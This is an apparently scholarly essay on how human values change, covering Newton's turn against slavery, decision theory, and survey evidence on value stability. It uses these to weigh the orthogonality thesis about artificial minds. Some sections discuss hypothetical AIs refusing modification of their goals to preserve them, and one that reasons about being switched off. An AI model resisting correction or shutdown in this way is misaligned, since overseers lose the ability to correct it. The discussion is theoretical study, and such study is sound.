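# Human value change through argument, conversion and experience, and what it shows about artificial minds

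## Why would human changes of heart tell us anything about artificial minds?

John Newton (1725–1807) was an English slave-ship captain who later became a clergyman, wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace" and campaigned against the slave trade. He turned to Christianity during a storm at sea in 1748, but according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Rev. John Newton*, his new faith did not immediately turn him against slaving, and he commanded three slaving voyages in the early 1750s. A sudden illness in 1754 kept him from sailing on a fourth. More than thirty years later, in January 1788, he condemned slaving in *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*. He wrote that his heart now shuddered at it, though at the time he "never had a scruple upon this head" and no friend had ever suggested one. According to Marylynn Rouse's *John Newton (1725–1807)*, the Abolition Committee ordered 3,000 more copies and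 sent one to every member of both Houses of Parliament.

Some writers cite people like Newton to argue that an artificial intelligence might reject the goal its makers gave it, however odd or harmful. If a clever human being can come to reject something at the centre of his life, they reason, a machine at least as clever might do the same. Other writers answer that people like Newton only apply standards they already hold, and that a machine without such standards would have nothing to apply. The disagreement matters in practice because a designer who expected a powerful machine to outgrow a bad goal would worry less about giving it one.

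### Final goals, and why an agent would keep them

A *final value*, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental value* is something the agent wants only as a means to something else. For most people, money is an instrumental value and freedom from pain is a final one. In a machine, "wanting" need not involve any feeling. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* ascribes a goal to a system if the system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. On this definition, a machine that ends up making ice cream in all circumstances has ice cream among its goals.

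The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its central claim, the *orthogonality thesis*, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. In his view, there could in principle be a brilliant agent whose only final goal is to count grains of sand or to work out the decimals of pi.

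Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, and much depends on that narrow definition. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan superbly and so counts as intelligent under this definition.

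Both Bostrom and Armstrong allow exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong also limits the thesis to which agents can exist, and does not try to show that one agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. He argues that denying the thesis implies some very strong claims. If no highly capable system could have some goal G, then neither training nor evolutionary pressure could produce such a system, and a human society with a million years and every incentive to build one would fail.

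Once an agent has a final goal, it may resist having that goal changed, which is called *goal preservation*. Suppose the machine that computes pi could accept a modification that would make it write poetry instead. It forecasts the result of each option and ranks the results by its current goal, the number of decimals computed. It refuses the modification because keeping the goal leads to far more decimals. The later machine would value its poems, but poems don't count in the current ranking. Bostrom, who calls this "goal-content integrity", expects it of agents with almost any final goal, because the reasoning doesn't depend on what the goal is. Instrumental goals are different, since a sensible agent drops them as soon as it finds better means.

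Bostrom lists several cases in which the same reasoning favours a change. An agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify that it had, because nobody would otherwise trade with it. It might change its values because one of its final goals is to become compassionate. It might delete part of its utility function (the rule that assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it) if storing that part used more resources than it was ever likely to be worth. He adds that humans often seem happy to let their values drift. For example, someone who is not fond of children may decide to have one, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

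### The argument from human value change

People, then, do not obviously guard their final goals in the way that the pi machine does. Critics of the orthogonality thesis build on this, and their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligent humans revise their final values on reflection.
2. They do so because of their intelligence.
3. An artificial agent of equal or greater intelligence would have the same capacity.
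4. So it would not keep an arbitrary goal.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach a version of it by objecting to how the word "intelligence" is used. The usual argument that AI threatens human survival needs a machine clever enough to escape human control, which they take to mean one with more of the general intelligence that humans have. The argument also needs the orthogonality thesis, which they accept only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching goals that someone else has supplied. They imagine a vastly improved descendant of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. It would be dangerous only if it could think beyond the game, for instance by realizing that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it must never conclude that some things are more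 important than winning at Go, or it might not stay devoted to the game. Müller and Cannon find the line between these thoughts arbitrary. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it, so they ask what would prevent a superintelligent machine from doing the same. It might be unable to reflect, might reflect without revising its goal, or might revise the goal without acting on the change, and they answer that humans sometimes do all three.

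I doubt that the line is as arbitrary as they suggest.

A machine built to win at Go can use every thought on the dangerous list, because each one is relevant to winning. It has no such use for the thought that other things matter more than winning. It might well consider that thought and go on playing, as it might with any sentence in a philosophy book.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a looser claim in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He grants that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is possible, just as there are brilliant people who now care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He therefore rejects what he calls the practically relevant version of the thesis. His main evidence is historical. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and he credits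 it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He adds that most of the best scientists and the clearest philosophers opposed the Nazis in the Second World War. Armstrong lists people such as the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard and the bomber Ted Kaczynski to suggest that high intelligence does little to shape ethics. Hand-picked examples cannot show how intelligence and ethics are related in general. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson announced a debate on the thesis with Nate Soares, who, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, bases a case for AI catastrophe partly on it.

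Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* gives the standard reply that a machine able to reconsider its goal may still have no motive to change it, because it judges any change by the goal it already has. Moral understanding is an ability, and no amount of it will motivate an agent that does not care about morality.

Dung recognises that humans are a difficult case because they do seem to revise their final goals, and he offers two replies. The first is to count only basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as human final goals, since nobody revises those. The drawback is that Newton's faith and his eventual horror of the slave trade would then not count as final values. The second reply is that humans and machines may differ. In reinforcement learning, the training method behind many current systems, designers specify a reward, and the system can become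 excellent at collecting it even when the reward is pointless. This reply is more promising, but it doesn't explain the human changes.

### What the argument would have to show

Writers on the subject often conflate three conclusions that need different evidence: that an agent can change its final goal, that it will, and that the change will be towards human morality.

Bostrom and Dung agree that an agent *can* change its final goal. Bostrom's exceptions are examples of such a change, and Dung accepts that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goal.

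Whether an agent *will* change its goals depends on its motives and circumstances. If it did, that would count against goal preservation but not against the orthogonality thesis. A machine that switched from making paperclips to counting sand grains, and later to calculating pi, would have been highly intelligent with an arbitrary goal at every stage, which is all the thesis requires. Much human change may be similarly aimless. Value drift, a gradual change that nobody decided on, is evidence that values change but not that they improve.

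To expect artificial minds to change *towards human morality*, we need a reason to think that reflection would lead agents with very different starting values to the same values. If it did so for every sufficiently intelligent agent, the orthogonality thesis would be false in any form that matters to designers. Even then, the outcome might not suit humans. Müller and Cannon think that there are some arguments that human extinction is the ethically best solution, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept them, though they do not advocate this view.

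### Six explanations of a changed value

What a change like Newton's implies about machines depends on what caused it. There are six main possible causes. Several can apply to the same person, and Newton's history has elements of all six.

*Prior standards* explain a change if the person already held values, including standards for judging their own values, that conflicted with the value they gave up. Newton put the Golden Rule from Matthew's Gospel on the title page of his pamphlet, and he had professed a religion that teaches it throughout his years as a captain. On this account, he had long accepted the rule and finally applied it to enslaved Africans. A reflective machine would likewise revise its goal only as far as its starting values gave it reason to. A machine that valued only the decimals of pi would have no reason to change, while one with many conflicting goals might change a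 great deal, in a direction that depended on the original mixture.

If *new information* explains a change of heart, the person's factual beliefs have changed but their final values have not. This explanation fits the British public better than Newton, who already knew the facts about slavery. He had spent about eighteen months in Africa effectively enslaved himself, and later served as mate on a ship where, by his own journal, 62 of the 218 captives died on the passage to South Carolina. A machine that changed in this way would be finding better means to the same end, as Bostrom expects, and greater intelligence would only make it pursue that end more effectively.

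*Social influence* covers attachment, approval, status and pressure from other people. Newton later wrote, in a passage Rouse quotes, that "Custom, example, and interest, had blinded my eyes". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens a lecture on moral progress with Newton, describing him as a devout man who felt no scruples about the slave trade until abolitionists seriously challenged it. But he may have had scruples earlier. Coffey (2022), in *‘I was an Eye-witness’*, argues that Newton was probably the penitent Liverpool slave trader whose anonymous account the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet printed in 1762, twenty-five years before the Abolition Committee formed. Derek Martin's *A lecture by Professor John Coffey* reports that Coffey relies on similarities of style and on close parallels between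 the account and the 1748–49 voyage of the *Brownlow*, on which Newton was first mate. If Coffey is right, the movement may better explain when Newton spoke out than what he had come to believe.

If people's values usually change because of social influence, the premise that intelligence produces the change is false. A machine would then change its values only if it sought approval, and it would adopt the values of those around it, whether good or bad.

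Another explanation of value change is *self-justification*, in which people's values shift to fit their past conduct because they need to think well of what they have done. This explains Newton's long blindness to the wrong of slaving better than it explains his repentance. As a captain, he regarded slaving as the occupation Providence had given him, and he required of himself only that he treat the captives as humanely as his own safety allowed. A machine with a similar need would come to endorse whatever it had already been doing, so reflection would entrench a bad goal.

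Newton left the sea because he fell ill, but nothing suggests that the illness altered his values directly. Injuries, drugs, ageing and moods sometimes do alter people's values. *Unreasoned change* is a change like this, whose cause gives no reason for it. Something similar can happen to machines. Bostrom warns that the values of a digital copy of a human brain could easily become corrupted during copying or later enhancement. Such accidents can happen to an agent at any level of intelligence, and an agent with a goal to protect would take precautions against them.

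Of the explanations for human changes of heart, only *moral insight* would extend the four-step argument to a mind with an arbitrary goal. On this explanation, a person sees through reasoning that something is worth valuing, although none of their earlier values implied it. Newton's account fits this. He wrote that the trade "was always unjustifiable" and that inattention and interest had kept people from perceiving the evil. If so, a machine that reasons well enough might perceive the same evil whatever goal it started with.

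An artificial mind would also have to be moved by what it perceived. Some philosophers hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings motivation with it, a view that about 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards in a 2020 survey that Dung cites. Dung answers that the view settles only what counts as a sincere judgement. If a machine declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, supporters of the view would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it would still have killed everyone. Newton's case can't establish that insight of this kind occurs in people either. He had professed the Golden Rule for some forty years by the time he published, and his prior standards explain his change about as well as insight does.

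## How can a change in final values be told from a change in factual beliefs?

New information is the first of the six explanations to rule out, because it leaves a person's final values unchanged. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, clearly separates changes in belief from changes in value, but the two are much harder to tell apart in real people.

### What learning a fact alters

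A utility function scores outcomes, whereas *expected utility* measures how promising an action is. To calculate it, one multiplies the utility of each outcome the action might have by its probability and adds up the results. Probabilities depend on what the agent believes, so learning a fact can change an expected utility without changing any utility. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with a shopper who wants orange juice and learns that the juice aisle is empty. The expected utility of going to the supermarket falls, but the shopper likes orange juice as much as before.

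Now take a diner who chooses between fish and beans. She enjoys fish, would hate to eat an animal that had suffered for her meal, and is unsure whether fish can suffer. Her utilities are as follows:

| | Fish can suffer | Fish cannot suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Eat fish | −20 | 10 |
| Eat beans | 4 | 4 |

At first she thinks the probability that fish can suffer is 0.1. The expected utility of eating fish is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7, which is higher than the 4 for beans, so she eats fish. Then she reads research on pain in fish, and her probability rises to 0.7. The expected utility of fish falls to 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = −11, and she switches to beans. The numbers in the table haven't changed. She switches when her probability passes 0.2, so a small increase near that point could make her stop eating fish overnight, and her friends might take this for a conversion.

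A second diner starts with the same table and the same probability of 0.1, which she never revises. But she spends a summer looking after an aquarium and comes to care far more about the suffering of fish, so the −20 in her table becomes −100. Fish now has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 10 = −1, and she orders beans too. Their orders alone don't show which of the two women changed her values.

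### Redescribing a new value as a new belief

With some ingenuity, one can describe even the second diner as having learned something, for example by describing the outcomes in more detail. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker used this method in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), which tried to explain behaviour without supposing that tastes change. In their model, heroin addicts have a constant desire for "euphoria", but past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so they take more heroin. Likewise, people who stopped wearing shoulder pads had wanted social distinction all along, and shoulder pads no longer provided it. A defender of fixed values could say that the second diner had always wanted to be kind to creatures she knew well, and that the aquarium merely added fish to those creatures.

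The other method is to treat people as uncertain about their own values. A third diner is sure that fish suffer but unsure whether their suffering matters. Her table has the same numbers, with the columns relabelled "fish suffering matters" and "fish suffering does not matter". If her probability for the first column rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the expected utility of fish again falls from 7 to −11. Most people would say that she had changed her values, yet the arithmetic is the same as for the first diner, who only learned some biology.

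Philosophers have argued about whether this kind of redescription is coherent. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that the strength of a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness. He thinks this should be accepted both by followers of David Hume, who treat beliefs and desires as quite separate, and by their opponents. David Lewis had argued that a stronger thesis, on which people desire a thing just as far as they believe it to be good, contradicts decision theory. His proof assumed that learning that something is true should not alter how much one desires it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that this assumption is inconsistent with the version of decision theory Lewis used, although it also refutes the versions of the thesis that allow only two levels of goodness. Lewis's proof therefore does not rule out treating some changes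 of desire as changes of belief about what is good.

Anyone can therefore maintain that final values never change, but if every possible change in behaviour counts as learning about fixed values, no observation could count against the claim. The claim also gives no reason to expect people to keep pursuing what they pursue now, and it requires them to have had opinions, long beforehand, about everything they would ever come to care about.

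Treating a change in wants as a change in belief has another problem. People who revise their probabilities correctly cannot expect the evidence to move them in a particular direction. If the third diner knew that a summer with an aquarium would bring her to 0.7, she ought to move to 0.7 straight away. But someone who has never used heroin can be confident that a month of it would leave them craving it, without craving it now. Since heroin is known to act on the brain, it's simpler to say that the drug changes what people want than that it teaches them something.

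Bradley (2008) describes three formal models in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. The most restrictive explains every change of preference by new information, a looser one also lets the person's prior beliefs change, and only the loosest lets fundamental desires change as well. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues add in *Preference Change* that preferences can shift when a person discovers a possibility they had not foreseen, or with no measurable change in belief.

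The redescription adds little support to the argument about machines. The third diner can change because she started out unsure of what matters, but a machine certain of its utility function would have no such doubt to resolve.

### Four tests

Behaviour alone can't settle the matter, but four questions sort most ordinary cases fairly well.

One test is whether the old choice would return if the fact turned out to be false. If the researchers withdrew their findings and the first diner's probability fell back to 0.1, she would order fish again. A harder case is a sociable man who loses all taste for parties after a letter announces his brother's death. A month later he learns that the letter was a mistake, but he goes on staying at home. The news caused the change without giving a reason for it, since a brother's death is no evidence about whether parties are worth going to. The test therefore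 counts this as a change in values. It could be wrong, because the letter may also have taught him how suddenly he could lose someone. He would keep that lesson after the correction, so a fair test would have to retract everything he learned.

The same question also works for slower changes. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes people who drive to a shop only for groceries and, after a hundred trips, grow fond of the route. If they would miss the drive even with no shopping to do, then the drive, which they once valued only as a means, has partly become a final value.

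One can also ask people to assume the old facts and see whether they still choose differently. If the first two diners are told to suppose that the probability is 0.1, the first goes back to fish and the second still refuses it. The test is harder to apply to abortion. Ragsdale argues in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* that people's judgements of abortion often depend on whether they regard the fetus as a fully human being. Suppose that a woman who has come to oppose abortion drops her objection when told to assume that the fetus is not fully human. Her factual beliefs could have changed, but "fully human" is partly a biological description and partly a judgement about who deserves protection, so she may have changed that judgement without learning any biology. The assumption has to be worded neutrally, for example as a claim about when a fetus can first feel pain.

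The order of events can also help tell the two apart. A man stops eating fish when he falls in love with a vegetarian, and some months later he finds the research on fish pain convincing. He may sincerely cite the research as his reason, but it can't have caused a change that came before it. The opposite order proves less. If the research had convinced him first, his partner might still have caused both changes, by lending him the research and by making him want to be gentler. Dates are also easy to get wrong when they rest on what people say later. If Coffey is right about the anonymous account of 1762, anyone who dated Newton's change of heart from his pamphlet would be off by a quarter of a century.

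A final test is whether the person condemns their earlier self or only calls it misinformed. The first diner can look back calmly because she chose sensibly given what she knew, but Newton could not, because he had known what happened on his ships. The test is harder to apply to people who plead ignorance of something they could easily have found out. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams (*Fieldwork in Familiar Places*, 1997; discussed by Feleppa, 2000, in *Book Review*) rejects the idea that earlier societies were simply unable to see that slavery was unjust. She blames "affected ignorance", a term from Thomas Aquinas that she uses for choosing to stay uninformed or refusing to admit that what one knows matters morally. A former slaveholder who says he didn't know may have stayed ignorant because he wanted to.

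Condemnation doesn't prove that a final value is new, either. Newton could condemn himself by the Golden Rule, which was not new to him. The man who stopped going to parties has nothing to condemn, though his values may well have changed. When the tests disagree, the most weight should probably go to what people say they would choose if their old factual beliefs were true, since that test holds belief constant and concerns choice directly.

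### Do moral disagreements come down to facts?

A similar problem arises when people disagree. If two groups could agree on every nonmoral fact and still judge an act differently, then presumably one person could move from the first judgement to the second without learning a nonmoral fact. The facts have to be nonmoral because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains, moral realists treat moral convictions as beliefs about reality too, so for them any moral dispute is a conflict of beliefs.

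The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that apparent differences in values might all be differences in how people understand the situation. His example was lending at interest. In Biblical times people usually borrowed out of desperate need, and charging them interest was a sin. Under capitalism, borrowers invest the money for profit, so it seems fair for the lender to have a share. Duncker called these "two different meanings of money-lending each of which receives its specific valuation". He proposed that the relation between meaning and value is constant, so that wherever valuations differ, meanings differ too. Ragsdale recounts the example in *Relational Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience* (2021) and still defends the idea.

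The example is convincing, but the general claim can become as empty as the claim that values never change. If any difference in valuation counts as proof of a difference in meaning, nothing could refute the general claim. Testing it requires independent evidence of a difference in meaning, and that evidence may not exist.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that most anthropological reports were of little use here because they rarely recorded the factual beliefs behind a moral attitude, so he did his own study of the Hopi people of the American Southwest, which he published in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, he learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One informant told him, "Nobody objects to this". Brandt expected many white Americans to object, so he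 looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. His informants did not believe that animals feel no pain, or that animals are rewarded for their suffering in an afterlife. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

Moody-Adams doubts that anyone could establish this. She draws on Duncker's notion of situational meaning to argue that acts and words take their meaning from their cultural setting, so an outsider can't be certain that both sides are judging the same thing. According to Feleppa, she also objects that anthropologists have often let a few informants speak for a whole society and overlooked people with less power, who may well disagree. The second objection damages Brandt's case more, because "nobody objects" is one person's report about everybody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to the first that careful interviews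 can tell us a good deal about what people mean. If they couldn't, observation couldn't show that moral disagreements *do* come down to facts either.

Richard Boyd, a moral realist, predicted that agreement on nonmoral matters would end almost all ordinary moral disagreement. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) use the term "defusing explanations" for such explanations, which attribute a moral dispute to ignorance, bias or faulty reasoning, so that it no longer counts against moral truth. The test case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on honour in the American South. They and their colleagues sent employers across the United States letters from an invented applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version he had killed a man who boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to fight. In the other he had stolen a car when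 he needed money for his family. Among the 112 replies, Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than Northern ones, but there was no regional difference over the thief.

In a laboratory study, an actor bumped into white male students from the American South and North and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85 per cent in the Southerners and about 35 per cent in the Northerners. Without the insult, it rose by about 40 per cent in both groups.

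It's hard to name a fact that would lead the two groups of employers to agree. Both could accept that the victim had taunted the applicant and that the applicant had killed him. Bias doesn't explain the difference well either, since Southerners seem willing to apply the same code to anyone. One could object that it's unclear how far the two sides agree on the facts, because a word like "insult" both describes and evaluates. But this objection weakens Boyd's prediction more than it supports it, because the prediction depends on separating factual disagreement from moral disagreement.

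Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser object that the regions differ only in how strongly they disapprove of such violence, which they don't consider a real moral disagreement. They prefer a study in which rural Maya people in Chiapas, Mexico, judged harmful actions no worse than failures to act that did the same harm, while urban Maya people nearby judged the actions substantially worse. But a difference in strength is enough for the study of changed values, since the second diner disliked the suffering of fish from the start and changed what she ate only because that dislike grew stronger. On this evidence, some moral differences would probably survive agreement on the facts, though none of these researchers got the two sides to agree on all the facts and then checked whether they still differed.

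### What value questionnaires measure

Psychologists who want to follow values over time need something quicker than Brandt's interviews. In Milton Rokeach's Value Survey, from around 1970, people get two lists of 18 values and rank the values in each by personal importance. The first list contains what he called *terminal* values, which are desirable states of life or of the world, such as equality, freedom and family security. The second contains *instrumental* values, which are desirable ways of behaving, such as being honest or obedient. Shalom Schwartz later built on the survey for research across many countries. In one of his questionnaires, people rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In another, they read short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to them.

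Rokeach's two lists do not match the distinction between final and instrumental values. Someone may put "a comfortable life" first only because poverty would keep them from looking after their parents, and someone else may care about honesty for its own sake. The survey records how important a value is to a person but not why.

Ranks also have to add up to the same total, so one value can rise only if others fall. Suppose war breaks out and a woman moves "national security" from twelfth place to third. Nine other values each drop a place, though she may care about all of them as much as before. Even the higher rank for security may show only that she has learned it is in danger, as the first diner learned about fish. Schwartz's ratings let two values rise together, which avoids the forced drop, but news of a war could raise a rating in the same way.

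Duncker's question about meaning also arises here. Ragsdale criticises Rokeach and Schwartz for assuming, without a direct test, that each word means the same to everyone. In a 1985 study, he asked people to interpret the values they had ranked. Those who ranked equality near the top tended to mean something different by it from those who ranked it near the bottom. A rise in equality's rank, such as Rokeach produced by confronting students with their own rankings, could therefore come from caring more about the same thing or from reading the word differently.

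A questionnaire can show that someone's stated priorities have changed, by how much, and whether the change lasts. To find out whether a final value has changed, researchers would also have to ask what the person takes the questionnaire's word for that value to mean, and whether they would still want what it names if it led to nothing else.

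## How often do adults change their deep values, and which experiences change them?

Most adults' values change little. Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, reviewed 19 publications on 25 groups of adults who had answered one of Schwartz's questionnaires at least twice. Values were moderately to highly stable, even through potentially life-changing transitions. The changes that did occur were small and rarely matched theoretical predictions.

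### Following the same people

Most of Schwartz's ten values fall into four groups, which form two opposed pairs. Conservation (security, conformity and tradition) opposes openness to change (self-direction and stimulation). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (concern for people close to oneself and for everyone else).

To measure stability, researchers correlate people's scores on a value, such as security, at two dates. A correlation of 1 means that people have kept exactly the same order, from the one who cares most about the value to the one who cares least, and a correlation of 0 means that the earlier order doesn't help predict the later one.

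Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, questioned four groups twice. Three of them, 811 school pupils in and around Germany and two groups of about 120 British students, were retested after three to twelve months, and the correlations between first and second scores on single values ran from 0.48 to 0.76. The fourth group, 135 Australian adults, was retested after two years, and the correlations ran from 0.26 to 0.58, though this group also answered a different kind of questionnaire. The Australians also filled in a checklist of life events, which gave 20 points for changing schools and 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher scores had changed more, but the correlation was only 0.25, so life events accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how much people changed. The changes also didn't go in a common direction. Tradition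 was the only value that reliably changed more in people with eventful lives, and it rose in some and fell in others.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. Scores from neighbouring rounds, one to three years apart, correlated at 0.53 on average, and those from the first and last rounds at 0.44. If every difference between neighbouring rounds had been a lasting change, unrelated to the changes before it, the first and last rounds would have correlated at only about 0.02 (0.53 to the sixth power). So people's answers change a good deal from one survey to the next, but much of that change doesn't last.

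The youngest generation changed most in the Dutch study, with a correlation of 0.34 between their values 12 years apart, compared with 0.47 for the baby boomers. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, lasting 18 and 26 years, and found that values keep developing until about the age of 40. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age, while self-enhancement fell.

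### Separating lasting change from fluctuation

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a way to separate the two kinds of movement. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which between 2006 and 2014 questioned several groups three times each over four years. If someone has a settled opinion and their answers merely wobble around it, their first and second answers should be equally good guides to their third. If they have changed their mind for good, the second answer should be the better guide. The model is:

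predicted third answer = *a* + *b* × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here *a* is a constant and *b* measures how predictable people are overall. The important number is φ, which is 0.5 if all change is temporary and rises towards 1 as more of it lasts.

One question was whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched between their first and second answers. If none of them had lastingly changed their minds, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer the third time by chance. Kiley and Vaisey found that 147 did, and take the excess of 18 as their evidence of lasting change. That is probably too low, because the 129 includes half of the people who truly changed. If 37 people had truly changed and half of the other 220 repeated the new answer by chance, the total would also be 147, and those 37 would still be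 under 2 per cent of the sample.

Of the 183 questions and scales they tested, 75 showed no lasting change. On most of the rest, they estimate that under 1 per cent of people had changed lastingly, and that no question or scale had more than 5 per cent. Their method would miss a shift that moved everyone equally in the same direction, because it would not affect φ. Four years is also a short time. Lersch (2023) used longer panels in *Change in personal culture over the life course* and argued that adults do go on changing. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the average change he found was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They analysed 609 questions from five countries and found that, with random fluctuation set aside, a median of 9 per cent of the remaining variation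 came from people changing during the survey. The rest came from differences that already existed when the survey began.

The average could be this small even if a few people completely reversed their values, as long as thousands of others hardly changed. The panels show that a change like Newton's is unusual, but they are not detailed enough to show what such a change is like.

### How societies change when their members do not

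A society's values can shift a long way without anybody changing their mind, through *cohort replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives an example from the General Social Survey. In 1972, 42 per cent of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries. The figure was 55 per cent among those aged 45 or over and 25 per cent among those aged 26 or under. About 47 years later, only a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, but views within each birth cohort had barely changed.

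A history of changing public opinion doesn't by itself show that anyone revised a value, because many of the people with the new values may never have held the old ones. This applies to the history Aaronson relies on when he credits education with improving people's goals.

Same-sex marriage is the main exception. According to Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain*, no American attitude measured by pollsters has changed more. Newsday reports that support for legal same-sex marriage among US adults rose in Gallup polls from 27 per cent in 1996 to a peak of around 70 per cent. In Pew Research Center polls, support rose from 34 to 49 per cent between 2003 and 2013, which The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* considers too fast for cohort replacement to explain. Kiley and Vaisey's panels confirm that individuals changed, since all six of their questions on gay rights showed lasting change.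 They attribute the large shift in opinion on legalising marijuana in those years mainly to cohort replacement.

Kiley and Vaisey point out that party leaders, including President Obama, endorsed same-sex marriage during the study, which suggests that people changed their minds about it through social influence. In *Democratic Experiments*, Fuerstein gives an explanation closer to moral insight. Following the philosopher John Dewey, he argues that people test moral beliefs by living with them. He notes that legal victories came before broad agreement, and that new social arrangements change the relationships through which people learn to respond emotionally to one another's concerns. On his view, someone whose neighbours are a married gay couple can come to feel the importance of interests that no argument had made vivid.

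Support for same-sex marriage was growing before Massachusetts became the first US state to allow it in 2004, so legalisation can't have started the rise, though it may well have sped it up. Even then, much of what a married same-sex couple's neighbour learns is information, for example that they quarrel about money and look after each other when ill. If he already thought that marriage was good for people who live like that, he can come to support same-sex marriage by applying the standards he held before.

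Recent polls strengthen the case for social influence. According to 560 The Answer's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows*, support for same-sex marriage fell from 71 per cent in 2023 to about 65 per cent in 2026, with a continuing decline among Republicans. Some of the Republican decline could come from people joining or leaving the party. But if people had come to support same-sex marriage by reflecting on gay couples' lives, it would be odd for the reversal to follow party lines.

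### Migration, war and parenthood

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies that had measured values at least twice. After emigration, values differed by about 0.2 standard deviations in the three groups of values for which they report results. Their figures for the passage of time alone were larger, from 0.28 to 0.46. The studies varied so much that neither average is very reliable, but there is no sign in them that emigrants change more than people who stay at home. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues questioned Ingrian Finns before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. The migrants' values shifted after the move and later partly shifted back.

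The largest change in Pop and David's analysis was for war, 0.94 standard deviations in conservation values, but that figure rests on three samples. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes two studies of sudden danger. Young Israelis gave more importance to security, tradition and power during the 2006 war with Lebanon than after it, and less to benevolence and self-direction. This comparison can't show whether their values after the war differed from those before it. Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its importance soon returned to its earlier level when the danger seemed to pass, as one would expect if the attacks had given them information about how much attention safety needed.

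So far, the evidence that parenthood changes people is weaker than its reputation suggests. Pop and David looked for studies of parenthood but had too few to report a result. Lönnqvist and colleagues (2018) found that first-time mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values, but found no similar shift in fathers. A new mother may rate security higher because she now has someone to protect, without having gained a new final value. Her love for the child is a better candidate for a new final value, but Schwartz questionnaires don't measure it.

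### Can one assess such a change in advance?

The philosopher L. A. Paul made parenthood the central example of *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it, as a first taste of durian does. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what they care about most. Having a child can be both, and so, in her more fanciful example, can becoming a vampire. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

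1. To choose rationally in the standard way, people must assign a value to each possible outcome and weigh it by its probability.
2. When people decide whether to have a child by imagining their future, the value of each outcome depends on what it would be like for them to live it.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own before having one.
4. So they cannot assign that outcome a value.
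5. Having a child may also change their core preferences, so even a perfect forecast would not settle whether to judge by their present preferences or their later ones.
6. So they cannot make this choice rationally in the standard way.

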